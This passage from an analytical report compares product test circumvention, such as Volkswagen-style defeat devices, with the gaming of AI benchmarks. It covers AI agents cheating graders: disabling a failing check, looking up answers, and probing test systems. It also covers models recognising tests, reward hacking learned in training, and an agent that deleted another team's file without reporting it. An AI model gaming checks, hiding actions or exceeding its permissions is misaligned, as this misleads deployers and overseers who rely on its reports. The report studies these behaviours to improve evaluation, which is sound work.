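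Another oven exploited the fact that the test measured energy use and temperature at different times. Laboratories first measured the energy needed to heat a wet brick, which stood in for a piece of beef, and then checked the temperature of the empty oven. In its eco mode, the oven held its set temperature of 190°C for only about 20 minutes of the 54-minute energy test, then dropped to 89°C. It heated up again once the technician opened the door to remove the brick, in time for the temperature check.

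One refrigerator's display switched off if nobody opened the door for 24 hours. The official test involved no door openings, so the display stayed off throughout. Including the display's normal electricity use raised the refrigerator's annual consumption figure from 169 to 186 kilowatt-hours and lowered its energy class from A+++ to A++.

The evidence on televisions was less clear. The official test video cuts to a new scene every few seconds, and one of the three models tested responded by dimming its screen, which lowered its power use from about 95 watts to 85. The manufacturer said the function also worked during sports programmes. The laboratory thought real broadcasts never moved that fast, but the project couldn't prove it. The manufacturer had declared 110 watts and claimed only an A rating, when the measured result would have earned an A+. It said it had left a safety margin for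 variation between sets. The project did not class this as circumvention, since the manufacturer hadn't used the lower reading to claim a better result.

The television case also casts doubt on the project's estimate that such practices could waste between 395 and 1,754 terajoules of primary energy a year in the EU. Televisions account for half of the lower figure, even though no manufacturer had overstated the efficiency of any television tested.

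### Changing one condition at a time

Manipulated products do well in the official tests, so ANTICSS could not find circumvention by running those tests unchanged. It changed only the condition in each test that looked open to manipulation, such as the room temperature, the load size or the special instructions. A small change should normally have a small effect. If the result moved by more than the tolerance that authorities allow when they check a declared value, and the researchers couldn't explain why, they treated the product as suspect.

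A washing machine with a capacity of 10 kg shows how this works. The official procedure tested it with full and half loads, at 10 and 5 kg. The researchers ran the same 60°C programme with other loads as well:

| Load (kg) | Energy per wash (kWh) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| **5 (official half load)** | **0.55** |
| 6 | 0.95 |
| 6.5 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| **10 (official full load)** | **0.81** |

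A washing machine should use more energy for a larger load, but this one used less at 5 kg than at 3 kg, and less at 10 kg than at 6 kg. Adding one kilogram to the official half load of 5 kg raised consumption by 73 percent. The machine may simply have been most efficient around the two official loads, which would also benefit customers who washed 5 or 10 kg, or a sensor may have detected the exact test load. The project couldn't tell which, and classed the model as borderline. Further runs at 4.9 and 5.1 kg might have helped distinguish the two.

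The same method can also clear products of suspicion. The researchers varied the surrounding conditions for washing machines and tumble driers to check whether hidden software was detecting the laboratory, as it did in Volkswagen's cars. They found no sign of it in the models they tested.

ANTICSS did not establish that its altered tests were repeatable or that their results were strictly comparable with the official ones, and authorities could not use them to enforce the law. A manufacturer could also design a product to pass an altered test once it was published. One of the project's laboratories therefore built a tool that picks refrigerator test conditions at random, which makes them harder to prepare for.

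### What counts as circumvention

ANTICSS defines circumvention as designing a product, or prescribing test instructions, so that the product behaves differently in the test and gets a better result. The product may detect the test automatically, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Someone may alter it before the test, as with the dishwasher. Or its software may keep it efficient while it is new, when authorities are likely to test it, and change its behaviour later. The project did not test any product for this last method.

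Exploiting a loophole differs from circumvention because the favourable behaviour also occurs in ordinary use, even if rarely. The refrigerator's display, for example, also switches off when its owners go on holiday. A test can also be unrepresentative without any manufacturer exploiting it. The official dishwasher test, for instance, didn't fully count the water and energy that machines with a built-in tank use to clean the tank. A regulator can penalise circumvention, but it has to change the rules to close a loophole and fix the test if it is unrepresentative.

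This scheme is weak because a manufacturer can turn circumvention into a loophole by adding a page to the manual. If the dishwasher's maker had also given customers the instructions for removing the rack, the same machine with the same results would have counted as borderline. The yoghurt recipe may have served that purpose. It seems better to ask how often customers use a product in the tested configuration than whether the manual mentions it.

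When the ANTICSS project ended in 2021, EU law prohibited products that automatically detect a test and change their performance, but not special instructions for laboratories. The project recommended extending the ban to every form of circumvention in its definition.

### Whether gaming hurts buyers

Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers in Europe may have gained from manufacturers' gaming of the tests, even when it fooled them completely.

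Their evidence comes from a Dutch fuel-card company whose customers entered their mileage at each fill-up. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. They divided the fuel bought by the distance driven and compared the result with the official figure. The gap, again measured as extra fuel, was between about 12 and 20 percent for most cars released before 2007, and almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. It grew by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on how they adjusted for the type of car, its age, the season and other factors. About 65 percent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since 2007 was false. These gaps are larger than the ICCT's 37 percent for 2016, probably in part because most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel.

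The timing suggests that penalties encouraged gaming more than labels did. For years, the same test supplied figures for labels and advertisements, and the gap changed little. The gap widened sharply after the EU announced binding CO2 limits in 2007 and several countries tied car taxes to the official figures. It grew at every large manufacturer. Reynaert and Sallee infer gaming from this pattern rather than observing it directly. They also count technology that happens to do especially well in the test as gaming, although it isn't circumvention.

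To work out who gains, they model what a buyer believes about a car:

believed consumption = true consumption − (1 − α) × understatement

Here α is the share of the understatement that buyers correct for. If a car labelled as using 5 litres per 100 km actually uses 6, a buyer with an α of 0 expects 5 litres, one with an α of 0.5 expects 5.5, and one with an α of 1 expects 6.

When there is no emissions limit, fooled buyers all pay more because the cars seem better than they are, and some choose a car that doesn't suit them. A limit changes the effect on prices, because an honest manufacturer has to meet it by adding expensive technology or by charging more for cars that use more fuel so that customers buy efficient ones. A manufacturer that games the test avoids much of this cost and passes some of the saving on to buyers.

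Reynaert and Sallee simulated this using the Dutch car market of 2007. The table shows how buyers fare when manufacturers understate consumption by an average of 5 percent and nobody sees through it, compared with honest behaviour under the same rules:

| Rules and assumptions | Effect of worse choices (€ per household) | Effect of prices (€ per household) | Total (€ per household) |
|---|---|---|---|
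| No emissions limit | −17 | −7 | −24 |
| Required cut of 3% | −18 | +34 | +16 |
| Required cut of 5% | −17 | +232 | +215 |
| Required cut of 5%, some models gamed more than others | −31 | +224 | +193 |
| Required cut of 5%, met with cheap fuel-saving technology | −17 | −358 | −375 |

The last row shows the opposite result. If the technology costs less than the fuel it saves, an honest manufacturer's customers save money overall, and gaming deprives them of that saving. Buyers may think too little about fuel costs when they choose a car, so manufacturers might not already have fitted such technology even if it would save buyers money.

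The Hyundai and Kia correction is a test of this, because the advertised mileage changed while the cars stayed the same. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2019), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, found that buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in future fuel costs. Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2 percent, or just under $300, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*. Some of that fall may reflect damage to the companies' reputations, in which case buyers responded even less to the mileage itself. The finding makes Reynaert and Sallee's favourable result for buyers much less secure, though the question remains open because they cite other studies in which buyers do take fuel costs into account.

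With a required cut of 5 percent, the benefit to buyers disappears once manufacturers understate consumption by about 9 percent. The real gap grew far more than that, though the real limits were also much stricter. The calculation also leaves out climate effects. Under the 5 percent requirement, gaming raised average emissions per car by about 6 percent compared with honest compliance, which cancelled the required cut.

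Gaming therefore helps buyers only when it lets manufacturers avoid a costly obligation. Labels that carry no such obligation, such as AI benchmark scores, are closer to the first row of the table, where gaming leaves buyers worse off.

Buyers who gain overall may still be angry, because they see their fuel bills but not the higher price they would otherwise have paid. Hyundai Elantra owners complained loudly about their mileage, and WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Kia to Restate Fuel Economy After EPA Determines Tests Faulty* (2012) reports that EPA had received complaints before the correction. Complaints alone couldn't prove the labels wrong, so EPA had to test the cars' fuel economy itself.

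Competitors have more to lose. In the simulation with a 5 percent requirement, a manufacturer lost 16 percent of its profit if it was the only one to stay honest, and gained 38 percent if it was the only one to game the test. An honest company therefore has a strong reason to report its rivals, but if regulators do nothing, it has an equally strong reason to copy them. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that European car makers felt safe gaming the test partly because everyone else was doing it, and a regulator could hardly take most new cars off the market at once.

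## Are AI tests gamed in the same ways?

A high benchmark score helps an AI developer win customers and investors, so developers have much the same motive as car makers to game their tests. There is good evidence that some have published the best of many results, and that models have trained on the questions later used to test them. Models also sometimes recognise a test, or pass one without doing the task. Unlike a car, which does what its engineers designed it to do, a model can pick up these last two habits in training without anyone intending it.

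### Choosing the best variant

Hyundai and Kia chose their most flattering runs on the test track. Some AI developers could do something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains that visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models picked at random and choose the answer they prefer. Their votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. If one model is rated D points above another, it should win this share of votes between them:

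share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 percent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the leaderboard let a small group of developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and the paper counts 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

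Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, listed the 100-point figure among the paper's factual errors. The figure does depend on how much the variants differ. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants. With a standard deviation of 20, the gain would be only about 31 points. But the researchers also entered their own variants on the real leaderboard and report large gains from a few entries, even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

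Any gain from testing several identical models is pure luck and should fade as more people vote. If the variants really differ, the gain will last and isn't necessarily misleading, because a developer that tries 27 variants and releases the best one has improved its product, at least in the voters' judgment.

A leaderboard rank does mislead customers if they get a different variant from the one tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on a leaderboard, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", than the one available to users. This is like removing a car's side mirrors before testing it. The leaderboard's operator replied that it had helped Meta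 with testing before release, as it had many other developers, but this doesn't explain why the versions differed.

According to LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*, the leaderboard operator's broader defence is that all developers are equally free to submit several variants. Even if that is so, a score picked from 27 variants isn't comparable with a score from a single entry, and a buyer can't adjust for the difference without knowing how many variants each developer tried. The operator could easily publish that number.

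### Training on the test

Much of a language model's training data comes from the public web and can include benchmark questions and their answers. This is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, was especially exposed to it because its tasks are real bugs from 12 open-source projects, and programmers had already published the fixes.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tasks and contamination. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required one particular way of writing the code, so they rejected other correct solutions. Others checked for things the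 instructions didn't mention; in one case, the tests covered three bugs but the instructions described only one.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, but GPT 5.6 Sol has since reached 88.8 percent in the compaction tests by Belcak and colleagues, which means it passed at least 26 of the 82. Some of those tasks may have been very hard rather than faulty, and a model can guess what a test requires. Memorization is another possible explanation, and OpenAI found signs of it in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the instructions didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the software had gained this parameter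 in about version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out anything the other model had memorized, and it could change its approach between turns. Another model rated how much the responses revealed, and a separate one checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three tested models could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

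This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, so it is hard to say whether a given score is too high or too low. The evidence is still enough to show that small differences between models' scores are meaningless. OpenAI doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately training on the test, and it says contamination is hard to avoid when the material is so widely copied. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

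### Recognising the test

Volkswagen's diesels detected the official test and behaved differently during it. Some language models now write, in their reasoning before answering, that they are probably being tested. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) describes one of the clearest cases. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told Meta that Muse Spark recognised Apollo's tests more often than any model the company had examined before.

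Meta's summary states that Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8 percent of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0 percent on internal ones. The report's detailed results give 17.6 and 1.0 percent. Those are averages across benchmarks, and two versions of a test called DeceptionBench, at about 36 percent each, raise the public average. The rate on the other four public benchmarks was between 7 and 12 percent. Weighting every sample equally gives about 10 percent for public tests and 1 percent for internal ones. The gap is large by any of these measures. Meta suggests that the model may have read about the public tests during training, or that the internal ones looked more realistic.

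Whether suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour matters more. Meta compared samples with and without voiced suspicion and found significant differences on three of ten alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines unanswerable questions, Muse Spark correctly declined in 86 percent of the samples where it voiced suspicion and 56 percent of the rest. Only 100 of the 1,180 samples contained suspicion, so removing them would lower the overall result by just 2.5 percentage points. Meta warns that something else, such as an obviously artificial question, might cause both the suspicion and the better answer.

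A result from ImpossibleBench, which gives a model programming tasks it can pass only by cheating, is more reassuring. Muse Spark never cheated in 100 attempts, and its output mentioned suspicion of a test in only 12, so stated suspicion can't explain why it didn't cheat in the other 88. But it could have recognised the test without mentioning it, which this method would not detect.

All of these tests concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Volkswagen's software could only use pollution controls that the cars already had. Similarly, recognizing a mathematics exam doesn't give a model the ability to solve the problems. The model might work harder, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but Meta found almost no voiced suspicion of being tested and insufficient evidence of deliberate failure in its tests of such skills. The 19.8 percent figure is therefore a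 reason to be more careful with published figures for honesty or caution, which also matter to many deployers, but not a reason to cut Muse Spark's coding scores by a fifth.

### Satisfying the grader

A program usually marks an AI agent's work, and it can only check for signs that the agent has done the job. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that their team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for agents that had passed in unintended ways. Some had looked up the answer, and others had exploited a fault in the marking. CAISI calls both cheating because they defeat the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or could have known better.

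On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found answers in online write-ups three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a later version of the software and read the bug fix. The model o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as a real repair. In one of those, it disabled the failing check. Another benchmark required agents to crash a server through a particular security flaw, but GPT-4o instead crashed it by flooding it with endless random data.

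CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. A more recent study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found worse results when it tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15 percent of all runs, compared with the 0.3 percent that Kouremetis attributes to NIST's review of its Cybench records. The honest pass rate was 37 percent lower than the overall pass rate, which is the measure used for other headline figures. The two studies used different models and tasks, and models may cheat more on hacking tasks than on office work, so these rates shouldn't be applied to AI benchmarks in general.

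Stronger models don't necessarily cheat more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. The institute suspects that training methods matter more. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert.

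Cheating rates can differ greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. With 25 scenarios, the 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol means very little, but chance can't explain the range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent.

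This range makes headline scores hard to compare. Suppose two models can each solve 50 out of 100 tasks without cheating. On the other 50, one tries to cheat 5 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and half of the attempts succeed. The first will score about 51 and the second 65. A buyer going by the scores would choose the second, though it is no better at the work and much less trustworthy.

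### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to cheat through ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. If the scoring has a loophole and the model happens to exploit it, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would an honest solution. Developers call this reward hacking, and many try to prevent it.

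Experiments show that AI agents readily cheat without being told to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. ANTICSS's definition of circumvention covers only what a manufacturer designs or prescribes. It therefore fits a developer that enters a special version on a leaderboard, but not one whose model learned to cheat without the developer intending it, even if both scores are equally inflated.

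An AI agent that has learned to fool a benchmark's checks may also fool its deployer's. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, and its classifier labels 217 of them as reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, and we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many uses they came from, but they suggest that the problem reaches customers. For a deployer, a model's tendency to cheat is part of its effective performance, and would be worth knowing even if it didn't affect benchmark scores.

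An honest high score can also be of little use to a buyer. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* states that Meta ran its own model and its rivals' at their highest reasoning effort, and that it used the better of each rival's published score and Meta's own measurement. This is generous to competitors, but the scores don't apply to deployers that use a cheaper setting. Testing at full effort makes sense for dangerous abilities, where underestimating a model is the more serious mistake, but a deployer is more likely to lose money by overestimating one.

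### Remedies for gamed benchmarks

Keeping the questions secret is the most obvious protection against contamination, and Gray Swan does this with its benchmarks. Secrecy may also make tests harder to recognise, as Muse Spark's low rate of suspicion on internal tests suggests. But it doesn't stop a model from exploiting faulty marking. For example, the benchmark on which GPT-4o flooded the server was CAISI's own non-public version. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, because outside engineers can't review the tasks. Whenever a tester runs a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the test gradually becomes less secret.

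Fresh questions avoid that problem, because a model can't have trained on something written after its training ended. It can still look up the answer if it has internet access during the test and the question comes from real events, such as a bug that somebody has already fixed. CAISI mentions a Scale AI test in which blocking access to a site that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15 percent. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a developer's score could rise between versions of a test even if its model hadn't changed. To account for this, testers need to run some older models on each new set.

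Testers can also reword questions or change the numbers in them, much as ANTICSS changed one test condition at a time. A model that has memorised the answers should do worse on the altered versions. But Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording alone lowers many agents' performance, so a drop doesn't prove memorisation. Testers can check for this by rewording new questions in the same way. If a model's score falls from 90 to 75 on the published questions but only from 76 to 74 on new ones, most of the first drop probably comes from memorisation. If it falls by 15 points on both, the model is just sensitive to wording, which a deployer would also want to know.

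Closing loopholes works against the tricks that testers have noticed. Several agents tried to edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified but gained nothing, because the scoring system restores the original tests before marking. Telling models not to cheat helps less. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more under the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

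Cheating that gets past these defences may still show up in the transcript, the record of what an agent did at each step. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. This is slow, and a small sample can miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1 percent of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts has a 61 percent chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts, though its own tool may miss some cases. Asking the model whether it cheated isn't a reliable alternative, because AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time.

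Publishing transcripts would let buyers and rival developers check a score, as rival car makers can retest a car. But transcripts contain the questions and often the answers, so publishing them spoils the test for later models. It may also spread the cheating. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. It seems safer to give full transcripts to an independent reviewer and publish only the number of passes obtained by cheating and the score without them.

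## What must AI developers tell deployers about performance today?

For most AI products, no law yet requires developers to tell deployers how well the product performs, so deployers depend largely on what developers choose to publish. Laws in Europe and the United States are starting to add some duties, but they let developers choose the tests.

### What model cards were meant to contain

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each model. The card would describe the model's data, intended uses and foreseeable misuses. It would also break performance down by factors likely to affect it, such as the people affected, the equipment used and the deployment environment. Developers would state the thresholds they used to produce their results and how they estimated uncertainty. Such a card for Epic's sepsis model would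 have shown hospitals which alarm setting was used for each figure.

Many developers cite this paper in their cards, but NTIA found that they follow it very unevenly. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the sources of its training data, including the 4.5 percent that came from the code-hosting site GitHub, but the card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. When a card omits information, a buyer can't tell whether the developer is withholding it or doesn't know it.

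The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive. Developers disclosed particularly little about how people use their models, which testers need to know to create a representative load. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score isn't evidence that its models work well.

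### Two developers' test conditions compared

Leading developers now often publish system cards, which cover a whole product, including its safeguards, as well as the model inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about safety, and the scores for coding, office work and long inputs are on a launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two companies report their test conditions as follows:

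| Condition | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Maximum, unless noted | Whichever setting scored best |
| Attempts | Average of five, unless noted | Stated for some tests |
| Input length | Up to 1 million tokens, depending on the test | Separate scores for two ranges of length on a long-input test |
| Configuration | With or without the extra safeguards, as noted | Research environment or API, which may differ from ChatGPT |

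(An API is the interface through which a deployer's own software calls a model.)

OpenAI's rule on effort means that different scores in its tables may come from different effort settings. A deployer that uses one setting for all its work may therefore not get all the advertised scores.

More effort usually helps, but Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort on FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks. At higher settings it solved more of the problems but also made small changes nobody had requested, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and the benchmark counts any change outside the task as a failure. Here Anthropic too reported the score from the best setting, 63.6 percent, but it also plotted the score and the cost at each effort level, which is far more useful to a deployer than a single number.

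The card also includes a result that comes close to effective performance for one group of users. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tests models on tasks that represent how people use the tool, in the same software its customers have. Fable 5.1 scored 73.4 percent at maximum effort and 68.0 percent at medium effort, where it cost $3.53 per task. The medium-effort score is only 7 percent lower, but failures rise by a fifth, from 26.6 to 32.0 per 100 tasks.

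Anthropic gives deployers more information about repeated attempts than most benchmark reports do. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it ran Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the 66 tasks and reported a standard error of about two points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points, or a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points either way. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, because a given model's success rate was either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent on two-thirds of them. This suggests that a deployer could learn which of these tasks to trust the model with, but not from an average score.

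OpenAI's general note on its scores covers effort and the test environment but not the number of runs. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra succeeds 88.0 percent of the time in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts. Neither figure gives the chance of succeeding on all four attempts. OpenAI does use the logic of pass^k for safety. When its testers repeatedly try to talk the model into giving dangerous help, the model passes only if it resists every time.

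OpenAI's page is more informative about long inputs. It reports a test that hides eight similar passages in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. Astra scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and 1 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91.5 to 73.8 percent over the same ranges. Results at two different lengths show a deployer much more than the size of the context window does, though the test covers only finding text, not reasoning about it.

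Configuration can also change a score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version anyone can buy, has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 55.8. The safeguards probably explain most of that gap, since they sometimes block harmless work. Anthropic publishes both scores and labels them. If it had published only the higher one, most customers would have seen a score for a product they couldn't buy. OpenAI warns that its results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools differ, but it doesn't say in that warning how large the difference is.

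OpenAI's safety figures, by contrast, make the product look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI built many of the safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and ran them without the safeguards that its products add to the model. It cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so a deployer can't tell from them how often Astra will mishandle an ordinary customer's message.

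### When the same benchmark isn't the same test

Developers' figures may each be sound but still not be comparable. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction, similar to one in its coding product, to avoid unrelated changes and produce clean code. Anthropic found that a comparable instruction reduced unrequested changes by Fable 5.1, but reported the score without it. Astra's 64.5 percent and Fable's 63.6 percent therefore come from different test procedures, and the gap is too small to mean much.

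HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical questions, shows a larger effect. Anthropic's card reports 62.1 percent for Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran the same model with its own choice of grading model and an adjustment for answer length, and got 58.1 percent. OpenAI's page lists Astra at 63.4 percent, so Astra leads Fable by either 1.3 or 5.3 points, depending on which Fable score the buyer uses. OpenAI may well be right that its method is closer to the benchmark's intended procedure, but a hospital would have to read the footnotes to learn that the methods differed.

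Developers also repair benchmarks that they think are faulty. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark and renamed the result "CritPT-Corrected" to distinguish it from the original. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reports in its card a partial score of 75.4 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reports only 70.2 percent for the same model on its page, using an offline version with the official tasks and grading instead of Anthropic's modified ones. Correcting faulty questions is good practice, as the trouble with SWE-bench Verified showed, but scores stop being comparable if each developer makes its own corrections.

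The software around the model also affects performance. Astra's launch page advertises a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, explains that this run cost about $19,000 and used software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests. OpenAI says, plausibly, that this set-up was closer to real use, but a deployer whose software discards that reasoning should still expect a different result.

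Published figures can also change. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results within three weeks of the model's release because it had misconfigured the tests. It rightly recorded the correction in a public change log, but a hospital that had copied the old figure into a purchasing document would have had no reason to look there.

By November both companies had newer models on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output "up to 30% faster" than before, which shortens the wait by at most 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives more useful numbers from an independent test. Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models for the quality of its work but last of 73 for cost and second to last for speed. An average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, and the model typically took nearly four minutes to begin its answer.

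Those results are for maximum effort. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, the default setting is "high". Fable 5.1's settings were low, medium, high, "xhigh" and max. If Fable 5.2 has the same ones, a deployer that keeps the default is two steps below the setting that took first place. Its answers will probably be cheaper, faster and somewhat worse than those in the test.

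OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5 percent of the cost. It noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in, as happens when a product's safeguards block a request. Leaving those tasks out gives a cleaner measurement of Fable itself, but Fable's customers get the fallback's answers too, so a figure for effective performance should include those answers.

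System cards and product claims may increasingly cover different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on safeguards. These matter a great deal to the public, but they aren't much help to a company choosing software to process invoices.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the clearest legal duty to tell deployers about performance. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess people's credit. Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions for use that state the accuracy the developer has tested and a deployer can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance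 for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. Their accuracy levels and the metrics used "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". These declared levels are close to the declared values behind fuel or energy labels. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

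But the act doesn't set a test procedure. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and for now the developer chooses the metric and the test data. Two makers of recruitment software could both declare 90 percent accuracy, one for agreeing with a recruiter's shortlist and the other for correctly reading qualifications from a CV. Both might comply, but a deployer couldn't use the figures to choose between them. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances may help deployers more, since a developer that knows its tool does badly on scanned documents has to tell them.

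Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. The Commission asked CEN and Cenelec, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the high-risk rules, including one on accuracy. Following such a standard would be voluntary, but a developer that did so would be presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards were due in 2025 and came late. That delay was the Commission's main reason for proposing, in November 2025, to postpone the high-risk duties, which were originally to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

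Once the rules apply, developers will also have to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale, to check that the systems still comply with the law. The act doesn't require developers to publish the results for buyers to compare, the way the EEA publishes data from fuel meters.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

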